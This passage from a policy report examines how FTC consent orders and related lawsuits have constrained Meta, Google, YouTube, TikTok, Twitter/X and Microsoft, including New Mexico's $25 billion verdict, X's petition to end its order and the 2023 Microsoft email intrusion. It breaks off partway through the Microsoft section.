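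In May 2023, Meta asked Judge Kelly to stop the FTC, and he refused that November. He ruled that he had not kept jurisdiction over the privacy terms, even though they were attached to the judgment he had approved, as MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* explains.

Two days later Meta filed a second lawsuit, claiming that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional. Another judge refused in March 2024 to halt the FTC's proceeding, and an appeals court also refused to halt it while Meta appealed. The appeals court wrote of Meta's five constitutional claims that "none has a likelihood of success", according to Fortune (2024). The lawsuit has been on hold for most of the time since.

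The commissioners heard Meta's objections in November 2024. Commissioner Bedoya asked why Facebook's agreement to possible changes in the first settlement no longer applied. Meta's lawyer replied that the 2020 order had replaced the earlier one and left that agreement out, presumably on purpose. In January 2025, the commissioners decided that they had the power to modify consent orders, subject to what the courts said.

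In May 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned Judge Kelly's ruling. It held that he had jurisdiction over the whole consent order and sent the case back for him to consider Meta's arguments. Meta told investors that the FTC then paused its own proceeding until Meta's two lawsuits were over.

The government continued to oppose Meta after the change of administration. In April 2026 it asked Judge Kelly to reject Meta's renewed motion. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) quotes the government's argument that Meta had negotiated in 2019 knowing that the law let the FTC modify its own orders. At a hearing in November 2026, Meta's lawyer told the judge that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

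The 2020 order remains in force, but none of the proposed restrictions has taken effect. Teenagers who were 15 when the FTC proposed to protect their data are now adults. Meta argues that companies will stop settling if the FTC can later rewrite the terms, and it may be right. But if tightening an order takes this long, companies have little reason to fear that violating an order will lead to a stricter one.

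### New Mexico's $25 billion penalty

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica and later added claims about hate speech and misinformation. Nearly all the other states settled, and only New Mexico went to trial over the scandal. Hendricks reported that Meta paid $459 million to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories, while ABC News described the states' release of their Cambridge Analytica claims as part of the much larger settlement over teenagers' safety.

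On September 25, 2026, the jury found that 26 statements by the company and its leaders had willfully broken the state's consumer protection law. The statements dated from May 2010 to August 2021, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026). Jurors could count one violation for each New Mexican the company could reasonably have expected a statement to reach, and the state did not have to prove that anyone had seen it. The jury found 2.1 million violations on some counts, roughly the state's population, and 43,899,725 in total.

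The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, which made the maximum nearly $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew ruled on October 21 that the conduct justified the maximum, then cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The maximum was a poor guide to the actual penalty, as Gray had warned about FTC orders. Even after the cut of almost 90%, the penalty was five times the FTC's 2019 penalty.

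The judge gave several reasons for such a large sum. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reported that the judge found the deception intentional and Facebook's promise that users controlled their data false. The company had continued to make promises that employees warned it could not keep. The judge also cited a private email about giving users a chance to change their settings during a privacy change, in which Zuckerberg wrote, "obviously don't encourage it". He concluded that the misconduct was central to the company's business, and he held its most senior leaders, including Zuckerberg and former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, responsible for many of the statements.

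Meta had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion, while the state had sought $35 billion to $40 billion. Meta says it will win on appeal. Its lawyers have argued that a penalty of that size violates constitutional limits on fines, that the state never showed that anyone relied on the statements or suffered harm, and that the law does not protect people who did not use Facebook. If the courts accept the last argument, the number of violations could fall considerably. Meta also calls the case a tax on speech. That objection seems stronger for the statements about hate speech and misinformation than for those about what happened to users' data.

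The jury applied state law and did not decide whether Meta had broken an FTC order. But its verdict is relevant because an FTC order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices during nine of the more than eleven years that the 26 statements span. The main accusations and findings overlap with the orders as follows.

| Conduct | When | FTC order in force | Status in December 2026 |
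|---|---|---|---|
| Letting apps take friends' data despite users' settings | 2012–2018 | 2012 order | FTC allegation, settled in 2019 without a ruling |
| Messenger Kids errors | June 2018–July 2019 | 2012 order | Meta admits the errors and denies a violation |
| Sharing inactive users' data with apps | April 2018–June 2020 | 2012 order, then the 2020 order for about two months | Meta admits the error and denies a violation |
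| Gaps in the privacy program | October 2020–April 2021 | 2020 order | Protiviti found the gaps; Meta denies that they broke the order |
| 26 misleading statements on privacy and content | May 2010–August 2021 | None until 2012, then each order in turn | Jury verdict under state law; Meta plans to appeal |

The 2012 order seems to have failed. It addressed the sharing of data with app developers, yet for years afterward Facebook let developers take data about users' friends while the assessor approved its program. The evidence against the 2020 order is much thinner, mostly an error left over from the earlier period and a disputed report on a program that had just started. The new order may have worked better, or the evidence may be thin because outsiders have learned little since 2021, as the later assessments haven't led to any public case.

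It is too early to tell whether the much larger New Mexico penalty will change Meta's behavior. The state's lawyers argued that Meta would change only if the amount affected its share price. *A New Mexico Judge Just Hit Meta With a $25 Billion Penalty* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the shares closed 0.47% higher on the day of the ruling. Investors may simply expect an appeal to succeed. Meta has paid nothing yet, and Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years, with 15% annual interest adding about $10.3 million a day. Judge Mathew has not yet decided whether to impose the independent monitor that the state also requested.

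## Google's privacy order and the children's data orders

Google came under an FTC privacy order in October 2011, the year before Facebook did, and the FTC has penalized Google only once for breaking it. In 2019 the agency settled two large cases over children's data. The order covering YouTube, which Google owns, required a specific change to how the site treats children's videos, and that change was still in place in 2026. The order covering Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, mostly required the company to obey the law, and the government later accused TikTok of violating the order almost from the start.

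### The first privacy program

In February 2010 Google built a social network called Buzz into Gmail. Tessler (2011), in *Google reaches privacy settlement with FTC*, reported that Buzz automatically created public circles of friends from the people each user emailed most. Those people could include a doctor, a former spouse or a recruiter.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained to the FTC, which alleged that Google had used deceptive tactics and broken its own privacy promises. Google paid no fine but agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices and to run a comprehensive privacy program, with the usual outside assessments for 20 years. According to the law firm Hunton, the FTC had previously required such programs only for security, which is meant to keep intruders away from data. A privacy program also has to limit what the company itself does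 with data, which was the problem in this case because Gmail contacts had been exposed without a break-in.

As usual, the FTC adopted none of the additional safeguards proposed in public comments, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011).

### The Safari penalty

Google soon faced another FTC case, this time over cookies, the small pieces of text that websites store on a visitor's computer and that advertisers use to follow people from site to site. Apple's Safari browser blocked third-party cookies by default. The FTC alleged that Google had told Safari users that leaving this setting alone "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out of Google's advertising cookie.

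For several months in 2011 and 2012, Google's DoubleClick advertising network got around the setting by using an exception in Safari to place a temporary cookie. The browser then accepted any other cookie from DoubleClick, including the one Google had said Safari would block. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, exposed the practice in February 2012.

In August 2012 Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, at the time the FTC's largest penalty for violating one of its orders. Google denied liability in the settlement, and Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented, questioning whether such a settlement could be in the public interest. The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, warned that companies that broke orders would pay many times what compliance would have cost. Google may have done so, since it could arguably have complied by correcting a sentence on a help page.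 But the penalty equaled roughly five hours of Google's revenue, which was about $38 billion in 2011.

The FTC based the case on the order's ban on misrepresentation. It did not allege that Google's privacy program was inadequate, so the program requirement, the most novel part of the order, remained untested.

### What the privacy staff saw

The best public evidence about the program comes from people who worked in it. In 2023 WIRED interviewed 20 current and former privacy workers at Google and Meta. They said reviews carried out because of the orders had sometimes stopped the companies from collecting data. Many also thought the orders were outdated.

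These accounts deserve some weight because they describe actual decisions, which the assessments of that period rarely did. The public also doesn't see the features that Google drops before launch, so a count of scandals will underestimate what the reviews achieved. But 20 people are a tiny share of the staff who have worked on privacy at the two companies, and people who review products for a living have some reason to believe that their reviews matter. The interviews can't show how often a review changed a product or how often managers overruled one.

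The complaint that the orders were outdated is understandable. Buzz was a single launch that a reviewer could have stopped, but the largest later cases against Google were about settings that hundreds of millions of people had used for years.

### Location tracking and account settings

In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google kept storing people's locations after they turned off a setting called Location History. A separate setting, Web & App Activity, also saved locations and was on by default. Forty state attorneys general investigated Google and settled with it in November 2022 for $391.5 million. Google agreed to give users more information whenever they turned a location setting on or off.

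Texas sued Google separately over location tracking, private browsing and the collection of face and voice data. Google settled the cases for $1.375 billion in May 2025 without admitting wrongdoing.

That September a federal jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for improperly tracking people's smartphone activity over nearly a decade, as The Tech Oversight Project's *Google's Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves* noted. The users had turned off the Web & App Activity setting, but Google still collected data about them from other companies' apps that contained its code. Jurors found that this invaded the users' privacy but rejected a claim under a computer-access law and awarded no punitive damages. Google argued that the data did not identify anyone, and said it would appeal. The award came to a little over $4 for each of the roughly 98 million users in the case.

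| Date | Subject | Who brought the case | Amount | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | Cookies in Safari | FTC | $22.5 million | The 2011 order |
| September 2019 | Children's data on YouTube | FTC and New York | $170 million | COPPA |
| November 2022 | Location settings | 40 states | $391.5 million | State consumer law |
| May 2025 | Location, private browsing, face and voice data | Texas | $1.375 billion | State law |
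| September 2025 | Data collected with a setting off | Users, before a federal jury | $425.7 million | State privacy law |

Only the smallest of these payments came from enforcing the order. The order's wording doesn't seem to explain this, because it barred Google from misrepresenting how much control people had over the collection of their information. The states alleged something close to that about the location settings, and the FTC had already used the ban in the Safari case.

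The FTC has not publicly explained why it left these cases to others, but several reasons are plausible. It may have investigated without the public knowing, since it usually keeps its investigations confidential, and found the evidence weak. The government generally has only five years to seek a civil penalty, and some of the location tracking went back to 2014. The states were already working on the cases and did not need an FTC order to get penalties. Google could also have pointed out that it disclosed the other setting.

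The FTC was still critical of Google's privacy record in May 2025, when it filed a brief in the government's monopoly case over Google's search engine. The agency argued that privacy protections in the proposed remedy were particularly important "given Google's past lapses" (FTC, 2025). By then it had gone nearly 13 years without penalizing Google under the FTC's own order.

In December 2023, Google announced that it would move Location History from its servers to users' devices. This is a more substantial change than a clearer notice, because a company can't misuse data it doesn't hold. The announcement came after the states' settlement, but Google was also under pressure over police demands for location records, so the change can't be attributed to the settlement alone.

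### A label for children's videos

COPPA applies to services aimed at children and to other services whose operators know they are collecting data from a child under 13. YouTube maintained that it was a general-audience site. In 2018 a large coalition of advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate, according to *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* by Fairplay, one of the groups behind the complaint.

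The FTC and New York's attorney general found useful evidence in YouTube's sales material. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes a presentation in which YouTube told toy brands it was "the new 'Saturday Morning Cartoons'" and a leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11. Meanwhile, Google and YouTube were telling the companies that supplied videos that YouTube had no users under 13.

In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million in a settlement with the FTC over children's privacy. Collins, in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy*, thought the other terms were probably more important than the money, and noted that some went beyond what COPPA required. YouTube had to build a system that let channel owners identify videos directed at children, and had to notify those owners that the law might apply to them.

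Since January 2020 the system has worked as follows:

1. The creator marks a channel or an individual video as "made for kids" or not.
2. On a video marked as made for kids, YouTube stops showing personalized advertising, which depends on data about the viewer. It can still show ads chosen to fit the video.
3. YouTube also turns off comments and some other features on the video.

YouTube made some of these changes voluntarily. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the settlement did not require YouTube to restrict features for viewers or to build an algorithm to find mislabeled videos. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter dissented partly because the order relied on creators to label their videos honestly. She wanted to require a technical check for children's videos that creators had failed to label.

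The commissioners who supported the deal emphasized how hard it would be to win at trial. The FTC would have had to prove, channel by channel, that Google and YouTube actually knew the content was directed at children. The label made this knowledge easier to prove in future cases, because a creator who marks a video as made for kids has told YouTube that it is directed at children.

### What the YouTube order did to children's channels

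In *COPPAcalypse?*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the order's effects on 5,066 top American YouTube channels, using data from 2018 to 2020. They used a method called difference-in-differences, measuring how much children's channels changed after January 2020 and subtracting the change over the same period at channels not aimed at children. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of anything that affected all of YouTube at once.

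Relative to the other channels, those making content for children changed in these ways:

- They produced 13% less content and shifted toward videos not directed at children.
- The proportion of original content fell by 11%, and captions written by hand fell by 27%.
- Users' ratings fell by 10%.
- Views fell by 20%.
- Both uploads and views became more concentrated in the biggest children's channels.

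Johnson and colleagues linked the concentration to YouTube's reduced ability to match viewers with videos. Losing personalized advertising would also give creators less reason to invest in children's content.

The method assumes that the two groups of channels would otherwise have followed similar paths. The pandemic complicates this, because it closed schools about ten weeks after the change and could have affected children's channels differently. Having more children at home would probably have raised views of children's videos, in which case the true effect was larger than the estimate. But some viewers may have moved from children's channels to the comparison group, which would make the estimate too large. The extent of YouTube's change is also slightly unclear. The March 2024 draft of *COPPAcalypse?* said YouTube had removed all forms of personalization from children's content, but the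 published version said it had "limited" personalization.

The study measures the supply of videos, not how much data YouTube collected from children. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that the order changed the product, because a policy that YouTube did not carry out would be unlikely to cut views by a fifth. The study also shows that the change left children with fewer original videos and hurt creators who had not been part of the settlement.

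### Has the label lasted?

YouTube's "made for kids" label has remained in use after the news coverage faded. PPC Land (2026), a site that covers advertising, reported that in April 2026, more than six years after the system began, YouTube published new guidance explaining why every creator must classify videos as made for children or not.

The weak point has been the one Slaughter identified, that the order did not require YouTube to check how channels labeled their videos. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC allegations that it had uploaded children's videos to channels it had designated as not made for kids. According to the complaint, YouTube had changed the labels on more than 300 Disney videos in 2020 and told the company so. YouTube was therefore doing some checking on its own, but even a large, well-advised company could apparently mislabel videos for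 years.

In August 2023 Adalytics, a firm that researches online advertising, reported signs that Google was still personalizing ads on YouTube videos made for kids. Google denied it. Anyone can see whether a video is labeled "made for kids", but outsiders can't see how Google picks each ad, so disputes like this are hard to settle.

Even so, YouTube's duty has been much easier to check than Google's duty to run a privacy program. A regulator can open a video aimed at toddlers and see whether it has the right label, as the FTC effectively did with Disney. To show that a privacy program is unreasonable, the FTC has to get internal records and argue about how good a program must be. Staff also don't have to win the same argument at every product review to keep the label in place. Once YouTube had built the system and creators had adapted to it, removing it would have taken a deliberate, visible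 decision.

But a specific change covers only what its drafters had in mind. YouTube's label does little for a ten-year-old who watches ordinary videos on a parent's account, and it did nothing about Google's location settings. A good privacy program could in principle catch both problems. The evidence suggests that Google's program sometimes caught problems like these, but not reliably enough to prevent a series of expensive cases.

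### TikTok and an order to obey the law

Musical.ly let people post short videos set to music. Until October 2016 it also had a tab that listed other users within 50 miles, whom anyone could follow or message. The app did not ask new users their age until July 2017. ByteDance, a Chinese company, bought Musical.ly that December and merged it into TikTok in August 2018.

The government sued in February 2019. It alleged that a significant percentage of users were under 13 and that thousands of parents had complained that their children had created accounts without their knowledge (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection*). The company settled at once for $5.7 million, nearly double the previous record for a COPPA case.

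A federal court entered the order in March 2019. It told the company to delete the data of known underage users and permanently banned it from violating COPPA, which it already had to obey. For ten years, the company also had to keep records and report corporate changes, but it did not need an outside assessor. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok’s $400 million*, the version the parties proposed to the court required just one scheduled compliance report, after a year. The government later described ten years of sworn reports, so the final terms may have been stricter.

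In August 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance on the FTC's behalf. The FTC said that TikTok had begun violating the order shortly after it took effect and had knowingly let millions of children under 13 use the main service. The complaint made several specific allegations:

- As of 2020, TikTok kept accounts that it knew belonged to children unless the child had explicitly admitted their age and the account met other rigid conditions. Its reviewers spent an average of five to seven seconds on each account.
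- Children could avoid the age check by signing in through services such as Google or Instagram. TikTok classified these accounts as "age unknown", and their number grew into the millions.
- TikTok collected more data than it needed from children in Kids Mode, its restricted version. It shared some with Facebook and another company to win back children who had become less active.
- Parents who asked TikTok to delete an account often had to fill in a second, redundant form, and TikTok often failed to comply anyway.

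One TikTok compliance employee wrote, "We can get in trouble … because of COPPA." If the allegations are true, TikTok's staff understood the law, but the order gave them too little power to make the company follow the law. A more specific order might have closed some of the gaps, for instance by requiring TikTok to collect every user's date of birth or to give parents a simple way to delete an account. More than five years passed between the order and the lawsuit.

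No court ruled on these allegations. The Justice Department announced a $400 million settlement on August 21, 2026, and its press release, *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026), stated that there had been no determination of liability. Fortune's *TikTok settles children's privacy suit with DOJ for $400 million* (2026) compared the amount with the $50 billion that ByteDance was expected to earn that year.

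### The price of ending an order

TikTok was to pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million only if a court canceled the 2019 order. Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, observed that the additional $100 million was about 17 times the original penalty. One interpretation is that TikTok valued being free of the order at $100 million. That would be surprising for an order with so little routine supervision, but cancellation would also remove the threat of contempt of court. The government would then have to bring a new case under COPPA to punish a new violation. Alternatively, the Justice Department may have just wanted a bigger total to announce.

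The government argued that the order had become unnecessary because TikTok had changed. In January 2026 its American business had moved into a new joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9%. A TikTok employee said in a sworn declaration that everyone now had to enter a date of birth, and that in 2023 and 2024 the company had required one from existing users whose age it didn't know. It had banned those who didn't respond. TikTok also used AI to search profiles, captions and messages for signs that a user was under 13, and had hundreds of people working on underage accounts.

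The 2019 order had failed to produce specific changes like these. But the evidence for them came from TikTok, and PPC Land noted that the company gave no figures for how many young children remained or how often its decisions were correct. The settlement would not have required TikTok to keep the new controls. Fairplay objected that the settlement ended TikTok's old duties and added no new ones, and contrasted it with the order that made Epic turn off chat for children in *Fortnite*.

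In a tentative ruling on September 18, Judge George Wu wrote that without more detail the court "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy", according to CP24's *U.S. judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026). Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reported that at a hearing three days later, he said he would not end the order just because the Justice Department asked. The motion before him concerned only the 2019 order, and the first $300 million of the $400 million deal did not depend on it, although MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) described him as rejecting the whole deal.

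The tentative ruling left the government free to try again with better evidence. Unless it succeeds, the reporting and record-keeping duties run until 2029, and the ban on violating COPPA has no end date. The government had also argued that TikTok's American business was a successor to Musical.ly "thrice removed", and that it was therefore unfair to hold the new owners to the old order. But the order expressly covers successors, and if a change of ownership were enough to end it, a company could escape its obligations by selling itself.

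## Twitter's security order before and after its change of owner

Twitter accepted an order on account security in 2011 and a much stricter version in May 2022, five months before Elon Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X. Within two weeks of the purchase, the executives in charge of privacy, security and compliance had resigned. Former employees later testified under oath about what happened after the sale, so outsiders know more than usual about how an order works under a new owner who never agreed to it.

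### Two break-ins and the 2011 order

In January 2009 an attacker used an automated password-guessing tool to gain administrative control of Twitter, then reset numerous users' passwords and posted them on a website. Other people found the passwords there and used them to send fake tweets. According to *Twitter Settles FTC Security Complaint* (Prince, 2010), a hacker broke into a Twitter employee's personal email in April and found two passwords similar to the employee's administrative password.

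The FTC alleged that Twitter had promised users better protection than it provided. Twitter paid no penalty, as is usual for a first offence. The order, which the FTC announced in March 2011, barred the company for 20 years from misleading people about the security and privacy of their information. It also required a comprehensive security program, which an outside assessor would review every other year for ten years.

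### Phone numbers given for security

The FTC eventually punished Twitter for using people's security information for advertising, not for failing to keep out hackers. From about May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked people for a phone number or email address to secure their accounts, for example to recover a lost password. It also let advertisers upload lists of their customers' contact details, matched those lists against its users' details, including the ones given for security, and showed the ads to anyone who matched. The practice affected more than 140 million users, according to the Department of Justice.

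Twitter itself disclosed in October 2019 that its advertising system had used users' phone numbers, though advertisers never received the users' details. In May 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty without admitting the allegations. The government based the case on the 2011 order's ban on misrepresentation and did not allege that the security program was inadequate, much as it had in the case over Google and Safari. The practice continued for six years while the order was in force. The required assessments covered security, so an assessor had little reason to look at how the advertising system used phone numbers.

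X now disputes that anyone was deceived. In January 2026 a California appeals court rejected a private lawsuit over the same conduct and held that Twitter's privacy policy had clearly disclosed it. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review who can bring such a lawsuit. The appeals court's decision weakens the FTC's case in hindsight. But Twitter chose not to contest it, and a person typing a phone number into a security page would probably not expect a separate policy to permit using the number for advertising.

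The new order runs until at least 2042 and binds any successor to Twitter. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) attaches the full text. Several of its terms became important after the takeover:

- Twitter had to assess the privacy and security risks of every new or modified product that used people's information.
- It needed controls on access to databases of user information and to the internal tools that could open users' accounts.
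- Managers responsible for these matters had to receive a copy of the order and sign for it.
- The FTC could demand sworn answers within 14 days and interview any employee who was willing to talk.

### Zatko's disclosures

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by Mudge, ran Twitter's security from November 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. Twitter had hired him after teenagers tricked its employees in July 2020, got into internal tools and took over prominent accounts, including those of Barack Obama and Musk. The weakness that let them reach those tools resembled the one behind the 2009 break-ins.

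In July 2022 Zatko sent a whistleblower disclosure to federal agencies, and The Washington Post and CNN made it public on August 23. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and was not on course to do so. He said about half of the company's employees had access to sensitive systems or data, and about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software. He also accused executives of misleading regulators and the board.

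Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, called this a false narrative "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies" and said Twitter had fired Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership.

Zatko testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 13, but Agrawal declined to appear. Zatko told senators that Twitter did not know what data it held or where, and so could not protect it. He also thought the FTC was outmatched and let companies evaluate themselves, which was close to Gray's criticism of the older assessments.

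No court or agency has ruled on whether Zatko was right about the 2011 order. He was unusually well placed to see the company's systems, but he had also lost his job there and had been responsible for some of the problems he described. The hearing did not lead to a new law, but it put a former executive's account of the order on the public record. The FTC was already asking questions by then. X later gave a court a set of the agency's demand letters that began in August 2022, two months before Musk took over.

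### The departures

Musk completed the purchase on October 27, 2022, and became the company's only director. The general counsel's position was empty from that day. The chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned on November 9, and the chief privacy officer resigned the next day. The 2022 order had given Twitter 180 days, until November 22, to set up its new program, so the three officers responsible for finishing the work left less than two weeks before the deadline.

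The government described the effects in a September 2023 court filing. Lea Kissner, the former information security chief, had testified that product reviews, data access controls and other protections were "effectively dismantled". Fortune (2023) quoted the filing's estimate that nobody was responsible for operating about half of the controls in the security program. Another former employee testified that the company had launched a new version of Twitter Blue, its paid subscription, too quickly for a proper security and privacy review.

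These witnesses had left the company and may have disliked its new management. But they testified under oath, and X's own petition confirms the executives' resignation dates. A security program probably could not have run normally without those executives. By this point, the order had failed to keep in place the staff needed to carry it out.

### Musk's instruction and the staff's refusal

In December 2022 Musk invited several journalists to examine Twitter's internal records about its past decisions on what users could post, and their reports became known as the Twitter Files. Bari Weiss, one of the journalists, tweeted that they had "broad and expanding access to Twitter's files". Another wrote that her team had been given unfiltered access to internal systems. If that was true, outsiders might have been able to read users' private messages.

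In a letter to Congress dated February 21, 2024, FTC chair Lina Khan described what investigators had learned. Musk had reportedly told staff to give one outsider "full access to everything at Twitter" with no limits. The company assigned that person a laptop and an internal account, which it intended to have more privileges than an average employee's.

Longtime security employees then intervened because they feared the arrangement would expose private information and violate the order. Andrew Sayler, the former director of security engineering, and Seth Wilson, another former senior security official, said they had declined to give Weiss direct access, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. They set up what Wilson called a "safer alternative", in which employees searched the systems for the journalists. The journalists still published their stories.

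Khan concluded that the order had worked, but she had a reason to say so because a House committee was threatening to hold her in contempt over the investigation. The employees might also have refused without an order, since giving a stranger broad access to private messages alarms most security engineers. No court has tested the FTC's view, stated by Khan, that Musk's instruction would have violated the order. Still, the account rests on sworn testimony from people who were there and who cited the order as a reason for their decision. Few other cases offer such direct evidence that an order changed what a company did on a particular occasion.

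### Was the inquiry harassment?

Musk called the FTC's conduct "a shameful case of weaponization". The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee agreed, and their case has some merit.

In a letter of December 13, 2022, the FTC told Twitter to identify every journalist who had received access to its internal records. The agency named four of them and asked who had decided to grant the access and why. In March 2023 the House Judiciary Committee (2023) asked the agency to justify the demand. Khan later answered that the journalists' own tweets seemed to contradict what Twitter had told the FTC about its access controls. She added that Twitter had correctly understood the question to be about consumer data and that FTC staff had accepted a limited answer.

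An agency enforcing a data security order needs to know which outsiders can reach the data. It is less clear why the agency needed to know the purpose of the journalists' access, and a request limited to users' information would have been easier to defend.

The company's complaint about the FTC's dealings with its assessor is more troubling. David Roque of EY, the accounting firm that was to assess the new program, testified that he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before the work began. He said the agency had listed procedures it expected and warned that it would follow up very significantly if certain findings were missing. After the weak assessments of the 2010s, it was reasonable for the agency to tell an assessor what to test, but nobody can trust the report if the agency also suggests what the assessor should find. EY resigned in early 2023.

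The FTC also sent letters more often after the takeover. It sent about 15 in the two years before the 2022 settlement. Fortune (2023) reported in July that X had counted 16 in the less than nine months since the takeover, roughly three times the earlier rate. The increase is consistent with political hostility, but one would also expect it when a company under order loses its privacy, security and compliance chiefs within two days. The order itself was not aimed at Musk, since the commissioners, two of them Republicans, approved it unanimously before he owned the company.

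X asked a federal court in July 2023 to end the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. Judge Thomas Hixson refused that November, concluding that the court "lacks the power" to release X from an order that the FTC itself had issued (Insurance Journal, 2023). X would have to seek release from the agency instead. The ruling did not establish that the FTC had acted fairly.

On February 14, 2024, the committee's chairman, Jordan (2024), complained that the FTC had answered a subpoena with a single document, and he set a deadline of February 21. Khan's letter is dated that day, and two days later Jordan again raised the possibility of contempt. The FTC has never publicly charged X with violating the 2022 order.

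### The petition to end the order

With the FTC's approval, the consulting firm FTI replaced EY. According to X Corp., FTI's review of the two years ending in May 2025 found that X had "implemented and maintained the Program" the order required and reported no material noncompliance. If the finding is sound, X rebuilt much of what had collapsed in late 2022, and it did so while under order. But X has kept the full assessment confidential, and the public part of its petition quotes no findings from FTI's earlier review, which covered the year of the takeover.

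In May 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel the order or end it by December 31. It argued that the company that signed the order no longer existed, because everyone responsible for the original failures had left. It cited as precedent the FTC's 1995 decision to set aside an old order after the company it covered, National Comics, became DC Comics. X also said that European, Californian and other privacy laws would keep its program in place anyway.

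X put the cost of the order at nearly $17 million since 2022 and complained that engineers were doing paperwork instead of building AI. In a sworn declaration, its head of privacy listed $15.6 million in legal and auditing fees and about 13,000 hours of staff time. Spread over four years, those hours equal the work of fewer than two full-time employees, so the claim about lost engineering time looks weak, though the fees are a real expense.

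MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reported that an Iowa-led group of 12 states supported the petition and privacy organizations opposed it. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), senators warned that X's argument would let any bad actor escape oversight "by changing its name". X's order, like TikTok's, expressly covers successors. In *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, Swift (2026) expected other large technology companies to seek similar relief if X succeeded.

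Whether X's petition succeeds may depend more on politics than on the company's record. The FTC has set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order burdened innovation. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the commissioners' independence from the president, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*. No decision on X's petition had appeared by early December, and the order against X was still in force.

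### What employees could do with the order

Sayler and Wilson could cite the FTC order, as well as their own judgment, when refusing an instruction from the company's owner. The order required controls on access to user data, and the company could face a large penalty for violating it. It also let the FTC question willing employees without going through management, so an executive who overruled the security team could expect the agency to hear about it.

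This helped when experienced employees could recognize a single request as dangerous and had time to redirect it, but it helped much less with work that needed many people every day. Employees could not properly review Twitter Blue when the company rushed its launch, and nobody could operate a control after the person responsible for it had left. The order required Twitter to put a qualified employee in charge of the program, but it did not stop Musk from cutting the teams around that person.

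The 2011 order gave Zatko a standard to measure Twitter against and an agency to report to, but by his own account he could not get the company to comply while he worked there. An order seems to help employees most when senior managers believe the regulator will act on employees' reports. If the FTC grants X's petition, an engineer who receives an instruction like Musk's will have to rely on other privacy laws and on company policy, which the person giving the instruction may be able to change.

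## Microsoft's security reforms after a federal review and a House hearing

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. A federal panel of experts, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated for about seven months and published its findings. When a House committee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in June 2024, it already had the board's detailed account of what had gone wrong and a list of remedies. The members who questioned Zuckerberg in 2018 had no such report. Microsoft accepted the findings and has since reported extensive security work, though neither the board nor the committee could order it to do any.

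### How the hackers got in

When someone signs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that lets the person keep reading mail without entering the password again. A secret signing key marks each token as genuine, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and does not need a password. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the theft became so damaging:

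1. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand, and after a major outage linked to that process in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them. No system warned anyone that an old key was still active.
2. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft looked into 46 theories and still did not know how it had happened when the board finished its work.
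3. A consumer key should not have opened business or government accounts. But Microsoft had begun listing both kinds of key in one place without properly updating the software that checked tokens, so its email service accepted either kind.

With the key and the flaw, the hackers could open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

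The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. Its security staff spotted unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, 2023, and the next day they received several warnings from an alert they had written themselves, which used a log of who opened which mailbox. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium license, and the British victims did not have it.

### The board's findings

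The board brought together federal officials and private experts and was loosely modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. Companies took part voluntarily. The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

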